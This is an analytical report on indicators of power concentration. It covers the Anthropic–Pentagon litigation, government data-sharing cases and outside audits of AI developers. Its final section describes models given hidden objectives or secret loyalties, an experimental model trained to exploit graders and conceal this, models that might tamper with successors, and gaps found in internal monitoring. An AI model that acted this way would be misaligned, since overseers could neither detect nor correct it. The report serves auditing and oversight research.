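The two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled on the one based on a 2010 law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process, and pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before calling it a risk. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

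On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the Pentagon considered necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

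On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former US officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because, since 2018, it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

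The final decision matters beyond the one supplier because it could affect how other AI companies restrict the use of their models. If the September ruling stands, those companies will know that refusing a use can lead to exclusion as a security risk, not just the loss of a contract. Some may then drop their restrictions before anyone asks. That change would be visible in their published usage policies but not in spending records.

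### Who could switch Claude off

The government first explained the designation by saying that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not, and the government did not rebut it. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Anthropic had handed the model over to the department or a contractor, the company could not access, alter or stop it. Anthropic also couldn't see what users typed. Its two limits were written terms that it had no technical way to enforce.

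The department then argued instead that the real danger was that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged new version. This is a better argument, because anyone who relies on a supplier's next model has to trust the supplier or test the model very well. But it applies to every AI company, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings users can't inspect. The argument supports thorough testing and a choice of suppliers more strongly than it supports excluding one company.

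The ordinary commercial version of Claude is different, because Anthropic's safeguards can detect some activity in real time and may intervene. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used that version in 2025 and found that it refused some requests, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Two agencies can therefore depend on the same company in different ways. An observer needs to know who can stop the current system, who can withhold the next version, and who controls the computers the system runs on. Cloud companies often control those computers.

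### Measuring dependence without spending shares

A measure of supplier dependence should include both its amount and its duration. For each function i that a supplier supports, let wᵢ be the function's importance, sᵢ the share of the work that a tested fallback could do immediately, and Tᵢ the number of days until a full replacement is running. If the shortfall stays constant until then, the expected loss is the sum of wᵢ(1 − sᵢ)Tᵢ over all functions.

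Suppose one company receives 60% of an agency's AI budget for eight office tasks. Without that company, a fallback could immediately do 90% of each task, and a full replacement would take 30 days. If every task has a weight of 1, the agency would lose 8 × 0.1 × 30, or 24 days of work. A second company receives 5% of the budget for one intelligence system. Its fallback could do only 20% of the work, and a replacement would take 200 days, so the agency would lose 0.8 × 200, or 160 days of work. By this measure, the agency depends nearly seven times as much on the company with the smaller contract, and the difference would be larger if intelligence had a higher weight.

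The weights are a matter of judgement, but the other two inputs can be tested. An agency could switch a function to its substitute for a week each year and record how much work gets done. Until it has done so, it should set s at zero, since an untested substitute may not work. The number of important functions with no tested substitute is also a useful indicator, and is much easier to explain to a legislature than a formula.

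Low dependence on individual suppliers can also weaken a check on the government. The Defense Department now uses several companies' models, so any one company's failure or refusal affects it less. In the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised its concerns. If all of them accept "all lawful uses", replacement times will keep falling while this check disappears. Analysts should therefore consider replacement time together with the number of suppliers that still refuse some uses.

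### The automated share of security work

The most important question for power concentration is how many people a government still needs to do its military, police and intelligence work. Contracts show what the government buys. No public dataset appears to measure what share of this work is automated, though several sources have some relevant information.

AI use inventories are lists in which agencies disclose what they use AI for. In the United States, a 2020 executive order required agencies to make them, but only for "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses, as CSET notes. This excludes most of what an observer of armies and intelligence services would want to see, so the inventories are least informative about the department that accounts for almost 99% of the potential value in Brookings's data. Even a complete inventory would not show how much work AI does or how important that work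 is. A program that sorts letters and one that chooses whom to search at a border would each be one entry, however many cases they handled.

Budgets separate pay from equipment, so a falling share for pay might indicate automation. It might equally mean that the government bought expensive ships or moved jobs to contractors. AI can also cost too little to stand out in a budget. Even if the Defense Department accounted for all of the $7.2 billion that Brookings found over 30 months, that would be well under 1% of its budget for the period. Yet Claude was in so many military systems that removing it took seven months.

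Police deployment figures usually count devices such as cameras and drones, or how often officers use them. A piloted drone replaces a helicopter crew, but someone still decides where it goes and what happens to the people it finds. One system that chooses its own targets is therefore stronger evidence of automation than a hundred piloted drones.

Counts of AI users are also a poor measure of whether AI has made employees less necessary. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in any work they haven't run through AI at least once. That rule would produce high usage figures even if every employee remained as necessary as before.

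Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition. This is still the closest thing to a measurement of automated security work, though it doesn't show which decisions the software took over.

An inspector with security clearance could measure automation directly by taking a random sample of, say, 1,000 recent additions to a watchlist and recording who or what proposed each name, who approved it and how long the approval took. If software proposed every name and analysts approved 990 of them within a few seconds each, the software would in practice have made nearly all the decisions, even though people formally made them. The inspector could publish the percentages without revealing any names. Legislatures could ask for the same figures on targets, arrests and intercepted messages.

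### Counting the people who must cooperate

Suppose a government wants to detain 500 protest organisers in one night. The table gives invented but plausible numbers for how many of its personnel it would need at three levels of automation.

| Task | No automation | Software finds and plans | Robots also make the arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the organisers | 150 of 200 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
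| Planning and giving orders | 15 of 20 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Making the arrests | 400 of 600 | 400 of 600 | 10 of 30 |
| Total who must cooperate | 565 | 402 | 12 |

Software alone reduces the total number of people by 29%, and adding robots brings the reduction to 98%. The software removes almost everyone who used to know the whole plan, so anyone who tracked only the total would probably underestimate its effect. The 400 officers who remain may receive a name and an address without learning that 499 other people are on the list.

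The total is also misleading because two people who can each block an operation can be a stronger check than 600 who can't. The government has 600 officers and needs 400, so at least 201 would have to refuse to stop the arrests. If each officer independently had a 10% chance of refusing, about 60 would refuse, and the chance of 201 or more refusing would be practically zero. Now suppose that the law required two judges to approve the operation, that the system could not start without both approvals, and that each judge also had an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one judge refused would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

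In practice, refusals are seldom independent, which is the best argument for large numbers. Soldiers and police officers watch one another, so a few open refusals can turn into hundreds. Two judges can't set off refusals on that scale, and a leader can replace them far more easily than 600 officers. The 12 people in the last column can't do so either, and they are also easy to replace. The leader needs only one of the two planners to be willing, and can choose both.

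Headcount also leaves out suppliers' employees. If the robots needed a weekly update from a company, the engineers who prepare it would belong in the table, because their refusal could stop the next operation. Anthropic's engineers could not stop the version of Claude that the Pentagon already had, so they would have belonged in the table only for the next version, and only until the department found another supplier.

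## Orders, agreements and court records: executive control of government data and AI

Without buying anything, a leader can reduce the number of people who must cooperate by changing who may search the records the government already holds. Tax and pension officials can often refuse to open their files to another agency, and privacy laws sometimes require them to. If the leader's own staff can search the files directly, they no longer need those officials to agree. AI makes direct access more important because it could work through millions of linked records that no human staff would have time to read.

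Executive orders, agreements between agencies and court records often identify the databases involved when an executive evades privacy laws. V-Dem's scores for legislative constraints may fall in such cases, but they don't identify the databases, and no democracy index counts changes in executive control of government data and AI. An order is usually public within days, and a lawsuit can force officials to describe under oath what they have done. The United States has produced an unusually detailed record of this kind since January 2025.

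### The order on information silos

On 20 March 2025, President Trump directed agency heads to give "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems to officials chosen by him or by the agency heads themselves (White House, *Executive Order 14243*, 2025). The order's stated purpose is to find waste, fraud and abuse. It also covers data from every state programme that receives federal money, even if a private company stores it. Agencies had 30 days to withdraw any internal guidance that hindered sharing.

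The order made it harder for agencies to refuse requests for their records, though it did not itself join any databases. Previously, an official who wanted another agency's records generally had to show a need for them. Under the order, an agency head who withholds records needs a legal reason, and the president can dismiss most agency heads. Such reasons still exist, because the order applies only as far as the law allows. But it requires no log of searches and assigns no outside body to check them.

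The access is also mostly one-way. The order's definition of an agency excludes the Executive Office of the President, so the president's own office doesn't have to open its records. The Secretary of Labor, a political appointee, gains access to all the unemployment data that the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, could already see.

Any later president could revoke the order. *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025, would write the order into statute, and only Congress could then repeal it. Passage of such a bill would be a clear sign that a temporary change was becoming lasting.

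### DOGE's access to agency systems

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House initiative that Elon Musk led at first, began searching agency systems before the March order. It placed teams at the Education Department, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), among others. The agencies' records included Social Security numbers, tax records, health histories and bank account numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Early Block on DOGE Access to Data Vacated by Appeals Court*.

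The best-documented case is at the Social Security Administration, which holds records on most Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025) reports that an appeals judge found DOGE staff there had more access than nearly all of the agency's own employees. According to MeriTalk, a district judge limited DOGE to anonymised data, which only trained and vetted staff could handle. The Supreme Court suspended those limits in the summer of 2025.

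Officials had told the district judge some things that were untrue. In January 2026, the Social Security Administration's *Notice of Corrections to the Record* (2026) disclosed conduct that may have broken agency policy and a restraining order of 20 March 2025. The law professor Steve Vladeck counted six material misrepresentations in the government's earlier filings. A letter from Democracy Forward (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, lists two dates after the restraining order, 26 March and 9 April, when the agency gave a DOGE team member access to personal data.

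A DOGE employee had also signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. It is unclear whether the group received any data. Staff had used an outside server the agency had not approved. *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (2026), from Rep. Larson's office, reports that the agency could not determine what was on the server or whether the data were still there.

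Even so, the full Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the limits on access in April 2026. Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) reports that the majority considered only the evidence that the district judge had in 2025, and found that the plaintiffs had not shown that irreparable harm was likely. The majority called the new admissions "alarming" but left them to the lower court. The government then argued in the Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026) that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. In *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*, District Judge Hollander (2026) rejected that motion in June. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that the ruling preserved an order letting the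 plaintiffs seek evidence on whether DOGE had defied the court.

Courts have ruled both for and against OPM over DOGE's access to its data. The Fourth Circuit lifted an early block on DOGE's access at OPM, Education and the Treasury. Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026) reports that the decision had taken effect by early May. But on 20 October, Judge Denise Cote in New York ruled on a fuller record that OPM had broken two provisions of the Privacy Act, which restricts how agencies disclose personal records and requires them to keep the records secure. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) quotes her finding that nothing in the record showed that modernisation was the reason for such fast and sweeping access. Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the plaintiffs.

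By then OPM had withdrawn DOGE's access, and many DOGE staff had left the government. The plaintiffs still want any remaining copies of the data deleted (Federal News Network, *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules*, 2026).

### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

After Watergate, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing taxpayers' information with other agencies except under strict conditions, one of which is that the requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's address. Under a 2025 agreement, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the IRS for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people it suspected of living in the country unlawfully.

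Raymond (2026), in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, reports that the IRS's procedure for handling immigration authorities' requests accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postal code. The IRS had shared 47,289 records, under 4% of the number requested, by the time a judge blocked the policy in November 2025. The low share isn't a sign of careful checking, because the D.C. Circuit appeals court found that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

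In this small, well-documented case, software took over a decision that an official could have refused to make, and it needed no AI to do so. A clerk who saw a request without an address could have sent it back, but the software only checked that the field contained the right number of digits.

On 8 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against data sharing between the IRS and ICE. The government argued that the injunction hindered law enforcement, and Judge Cornelia Pillard replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". The case could still end differently, because the injunction is preliminary and Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports a finding only that the sharing was likely illegal.

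### SAVE and the voter rolls

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE) dates from 1986, when Congress wanted a way to check whether immigrants applying for benefits were eligible. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) compares the old system with the version that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched in 2025. Agencies using the old system normally looked up one person at a time by immigration number. It could not search by Social Security number and generally could not check anyone born in the United States.

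The new version connects SAVE to Social Security records and accepts whole lists of people. A state uploads its voters' names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS passes them to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether each detail matches and whether its records show the person as a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the state supplied only part of a number, DHS receives the full number and keeps it. The state gets either a confirmation of citizenship or an instruction to look further, in which case it may have to ask the voter for proof.

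SAVE therefore expanded beyond benefits to elections, and beyond immigrants to almost everyone. States could still decline to upload their voter rolls. Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* describes a separate Justice Department policy of collecting unredacted voter rolls. That policy threatened to make the states' choice less important, because the department could compare the rolls with immigration databases itself.

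The Privacy Act requires agencies to announce such changes, but the government gave public notice late. The expanded system began in May 2025. In its *Notice of Factual Developments Relevant to Count IX* (2025), the government told a court in a related case that both agencies had issued notices, but that was in November. Joffe-Block (2026), in *federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*, reports that the government had not followed the required steps.

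In June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the new version. She found that Congress had expressly forbidden centralising Americans' identifying information and that the agencies knew this (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend her ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on a 1996 law that bars any agency or official from restricting the flow of citizenship information to DHS, whatever other laws say. The majority thought this law probably overrides the privacy statutes, while the dissent argued that it limits officials but does not override other acts of Congress. The majority's reading could weaken any agency's grounds for withholding citizenship data from DHS, including data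 unrelated to SAVE.

| Records and recipient | Latest known ruling | Position after it |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security records, DOGE | Fourth Circuit, April 2026; district court, June 2026 | No limits on access; plaintiffs may seek evidence |
| Education, Treasury and OPM records, DOGE | Fourth Circuit, in effect by May 2026 | Early block lifted |
| OPM personnel records, DOGE | New York district court, 20 October 2026 | Disclosure unlawful; remedy undecided |
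| Tax addresses, ICE | D.C. Circuit, 8 September 2026 | Sharing blocked while the case continues |
| Social Security records, DHS through SAVE | Supreme Court, 25 September 2026 | System may run during the appeal |
| State voter rolls, Justice Department | D.C. district court, 2 November 2026 | Policy struck down; government is appealing |

The last row comes from *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026), in which Judge Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to suspend an October ruling against the policy. The table is not a score for or against the government. The Fourth Circuit's Social Security decision, for example, was about irreparable harm on an old record, not about whether the access was lawful.

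### What each side can prove

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) presents the government's main argument for the March order, which is that separate databases hide fraud and errors. The problem is real. Federal agencies estimated about $162 billion in improper payments for fiscal year 2024, although that total includes paperwork failures as well as fraud. Joining records can help. When Congress gave the Treasury temporary access to Social Security's full list of deaths, the Treasury reported that it had prevented or recovered $31 million in five months. Shared records can also improve services, because people don't have to prove the same fact to every office.

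These benefits justify matching specific records better than they justify general access. To stop a payment to a dead person, the Treasury needs a name, an identification number and a date of death, but not the person's medical history.

NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the government told the Supreme Court the new SAVE system had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens. That is about one voter in 2,300, and some of those flagged were citizens. Social Security's records can be out of date for people who have naturalised, including a Louisiana voter whose case the Supreme Court discussed. Nobody can calculate the system's error rate without knowing how many of the 28,635 were noncitizens.

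Critics such as POGO, an American watchdog group, argue that the March order ignores good data-security practice and serves deportation at the expense of privacy. The evidence for the security criticism is strong, since the most damaging facts about the outside server come from the government's own filing. There is less evidence that officials used combined records against political opponents. The voter agreement is the closest example, but the rulings against the government rest on privacy and administrative law, not on a finding of political persecution.

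### Estonia's X-Road

Estonia has linked its government databases far more thoroughly than the United States has. Its X-Road system, in use since 2001, connects hundreds of public bodies and companies, but each keeps its own data. If a hospital needs a patient's address, its server sends a signed request to the population register. The register's server checks whether the hospital has permission for that type of query and, if so, returns only the address. Both sides keep a time-stamped record of the exchange.

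Estonians can also use the Data Tracker, a tool on a government website, to see which bodies have looked up their data. Anyone who finds a suspicious search can ask the body for an explanation or complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate. The tool covers only databases whose owners have connected it, and investigators may hide some searches. But secretly searching the whole population would be risky in any database it covers, since the search would leave an entry that every citizen could find. An American voter whom SAVE confirms as a citizen would not normally learn of the search.

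Who controls access to government databases is a better warning sign than how many databases are linked. By the number of linked databases alone, Estonia would look more dangerous than the United States. Control depends on whether the owner of each database can refuse a query and whether someone outside the chain of command can see that query. The Social Security Administration had records of access to its data, but it could use them to reconstruct only part of what DOGE had done, and outsiders could not read them. The plaintiffs did not learn of the access granted on 26 March 2025 until almost ten months later.

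Logs alone cannot protect citizens. A government that controlled the database owners, the inspectorate and the courts could widen everyone's permissions and ignore complaints. X-Road would then be a very efficient tool for a ruler, so monitors should watch for changes to its rules even if the software stays the same.

### What to count

A count of linked databases is still useful if observers record the direction of each link, its legal purpose and whether the recipient keeps a copy. Otherwise, a yes-or-no answer about a citizen's age and a transfer of the whole register would each count as one link. Observers should also record how long each link operated before the public heard of it. For the expanded SAVE, this was about six months, based on the official notices.

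The number of officials with cross-agency access can also mislead, because it does not show how many people's help a leader would need to obtain all the records. Suppose 1,000 clerks can each open a separate set of 20,000 files. A leader who wants all 20 million files needs the help of all 1,000 clerks. If 20 new officials can each open every file, the number of people with access rises by only 2%, but the leader now needs only one person's help. A monitor should therefore ask for the largest number of people's records that a single official can search without anyone else's approval.

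Monitors can count dismissals of inspectors general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Monitors should also count vacancies and replacements, since a watchdog's office can stay open under someone loyal to the leader, and the times an agency acts against an inspector's objection or a court order, as the Social Security Administration appears to have done twice in the spring of 2025.

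The AI figure to track is the number of systems that can search several agencies' records and take instructions from the leader's office without those agencies' consent. No public source appears to count these systems in the United States. SAVE and the tax procedure would not count because they are ordinary database matching. The first place to look is the Executive Office of the President, but an inventory that used the March order's definition of an agency would miss any such system there.

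### Why one country cannot supply a rate

The American record shows that an executive can open and combine large stores of personal data within months, mostly without new legislation, in a country with strong privacy laws and independent courts. It also indicates how long a legal check can take. The expanded SAVE ran for about 13 months before a judge blocked it, and the block lasted only three months.

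The available evidence cannot show how often such steps lead to a lasting concentration of power. Measuring that would require a list of all countries that linked their government records in a given period, including those like Estonia where nothing alarming followed, and a comparison with countries that kept them separate. The American cases are not six independent observations, because they involve one administration and overlapping policies, and Sooknanan decided two of them.

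Court records have the same bias as known cases of surveillance abuse, because they exist only where people can still sue. If countries were ranked by how many unlawful searches their courts had found, the most repressive would appear among the safest.

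## Audits, disclosures and insider testimony from AI developers

To learn who at an AI developer can change its models' goals, or who has recently used its strongest unreleased model, the public depends on what the company publishes, what it lets auditors see, and what employees reveal. The public has nothing comparable to the privacy law that American plaintiffs used to make federal agencies explain who had opened which files.

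A few insiders have captured a developer if they can direct its best models and computing power for their own purposes, and nobody else can find out or refuse. Nobody appears to have shown that this has happened at a frontier developer.

### Signs of capture

| Sign | Where the evidence would be | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| One person can change training goals alone | Approval records for training runs and for the rules on model behaviour | Training staff, and auditors who can read those records |
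| Insiders use the strongest models without logs | Computing use that the logs don't explain | Security staff; a cloud supplier might see the total |
| Reviewers lose their posts or their veto | Staff lists, board minutes, departures | Employees and directors at once, the public later |
| Voting control passes to fewer people | Share registers, charters, securities filings | Shareholders and regulators, and the public if the company files |
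| A model favours one person | The model's answers, internal workings and training data | Auditors with deep access, and users only by luck |

Voting control is the easiest indicator to check. Anthropic has filed a registration statement with the US securities regulator (linked in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), and such filings must disclose who holds the votes. At OpenAI, some of the limits on directors come from agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who secured 20 concessions when the company restructured. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important concession to be the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. If the parties weakened that requirement, outsiders could at least tell when it changed.

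But shareholder votes give only formal control. A founder may hold a majority for years without abusing it, and an executive with no shares could control the models if no one else had the right passwords.

The removal of reviewers is harder to interpret, because commercial pressure could produce the same departures as an attempt to concentrate power. A New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, found that OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams and lost the directors who tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. It attributed these changes to commercial pressure. The investigation drew on memos by the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while working at OpenAI. Notes from the time are better evidence than later recollections, though Amodei now runs Anthropic, a competitor.

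Only a handful of engineers may be able to see unlogged use, and the systems that would record it have gaps. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had a staff member spend three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI with a researcher from another group. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These systems monitor AI agents rather than executives, who might have the authority to switch the monitoring off. Forethought therefore recommends security that holds even against a company's senior executives.

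### What a secret loyalty would look like in evidence

A model with a secret loyalty might treat one person better than others who make the same request. There might also be evidence in how it was built. Its training data might contain examples that reward outcomes that benefit that person. The training code might include a step that nobody on the team can explain, or the records might show that the model in use isn't the one the documented process produced. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the data and code as well as the model.

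A model's favourable treatment of its developer's chief executive proves little on its own, because the model may be repeating praise found online. An auditor could compare the model with earlier versions and with other companies' models, and check whether the preference affects its actions as well as its writing.

Ordinary testing can miss a model's hidden loyalty because it may affect very few conversations. If it affects one request in a million, a test with 100,000 randomly chosen requests would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. With three million requests the chance would be 95%, but someone would still have to notice that the answer was odd.

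The timing of tests is another problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before its release is too late for some of the worst risks. For example, a model that the company already uses internally might tamper with its successor. The argument is about models that go wrong by themselves, but it applies equally to the chain of secretly loyal models that Forethought describes.

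### Experiments with planted objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective to test whether auditors could find it. They trained the model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, even where this meant exploiting the graders' supposed errors in ways users wouldn't want. The model did not disclose this objective when asked.

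Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its trained parameters and training data, and all three identified the objective. Their methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and tools that pick out concepts in a model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send requests and read the replies, as a customer would, and it failed. Four teams and one model are too few to establish how much each type of access helps, since the fourth team may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

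Anthropic researchers later gave the same puzzle to an AI agent, which solved it in 13% of single investigations (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, 2025). Pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Current agents would probably do better. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the problem of capture, because the 14 behaviours planted in its 56 models include secret loyalties to countries. Its auditing agent's success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

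These auditors knew there was something to find, and the people who planted it gave them the real data because they wanted a fair test. Auditors at a captured company might not have these advantages. The objective in the first experiment also affected many everyday answers, whereas a loyalty to one person might affect almost none. An audit that finds a loyalty is therefore strong evidence that one exists, but finding nothing is fairly weak evidence that there is none, particularly if the suspects chose what the auditors could see.

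### The access that Anthropic and OpenAI granted in 2026

Outside auditors gained much better access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings.

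| Assessor | What it may inspect | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Its assessments; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models (some unreleased), training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
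| METR at OpenAI | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its findings, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and some internal tests and transcripts | One report, with nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings, mainly to monitor and debug training | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

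Altman promised employee-like access in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to what an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen access, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

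Conversations with staff matter a great deal for detecting capture, because an engineer may know about an odd, undocumented instruction. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. OpenAI's rules are stricter. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bar it from publishing what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a reasonable protection against rumours, but company leaders under suspicion might be the ones deciding whether to confirm the evidence against them. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

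OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for a security flaw, since publishing it early would help attackers. But if assessors found a case of capture, telling OpenAI first would warn the people responsible.

Transluce can partly bypass OpenAI's management by taking disputes directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This second source of information is valuable because OpenAI has given the committee the authority to delay a release, but its regular briefings come from company leadership.

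None of the published assignments is to look for capture by insiders. Apollo, for example, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that a chief executive had made personally loyal might pass, because it would be doing what the person in charge of its development intended. To detect that loyalty, an assessor would have to compare the model with a written standard that the executive could not change alone.

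Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a check at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The terms Anthropic published a month later don't change this. Leaders who had captured the company could end the arrangement, but that would be hard to do quietly, so a sudden end to an evaluator's access would be a useful warning sign.

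### What METR learned about Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports with some details removed, and METR has read the internal versions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After reading examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

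The reviewers worked only from the internal report, without the access announced five days earlier. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR's review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It did not examine whether a few people at Anthropic could take control of the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to that subject when it claims that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low", which it discusses in less than one of its 186 pages. METR's qualified agreement is therefore not evidence that Anthropic is safe from its own insiders.

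METR's next assessment is more relevant to power concentration because it measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which affects how large a private lead can grow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant but had not reached a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

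The public sentence was close to the company's best estimate but left out the uncertainty, which readers watching a threshold most need to know. METR used its access to correct this omission within three months, but readers still have to take much of the correction on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the redaction rights it had announced in October covered only narrow categories. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out.

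### Resignations as evidence

*AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. His personal estimate supports Coxon's concern about the future more than it contradicts it.

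By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) quotes Robinson describing the company's culture as "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism deserves attention because Robinson was well placed to compare what the company knew with what it published. But both the criticism and OpenAI's reply are too general for outsiders to check.

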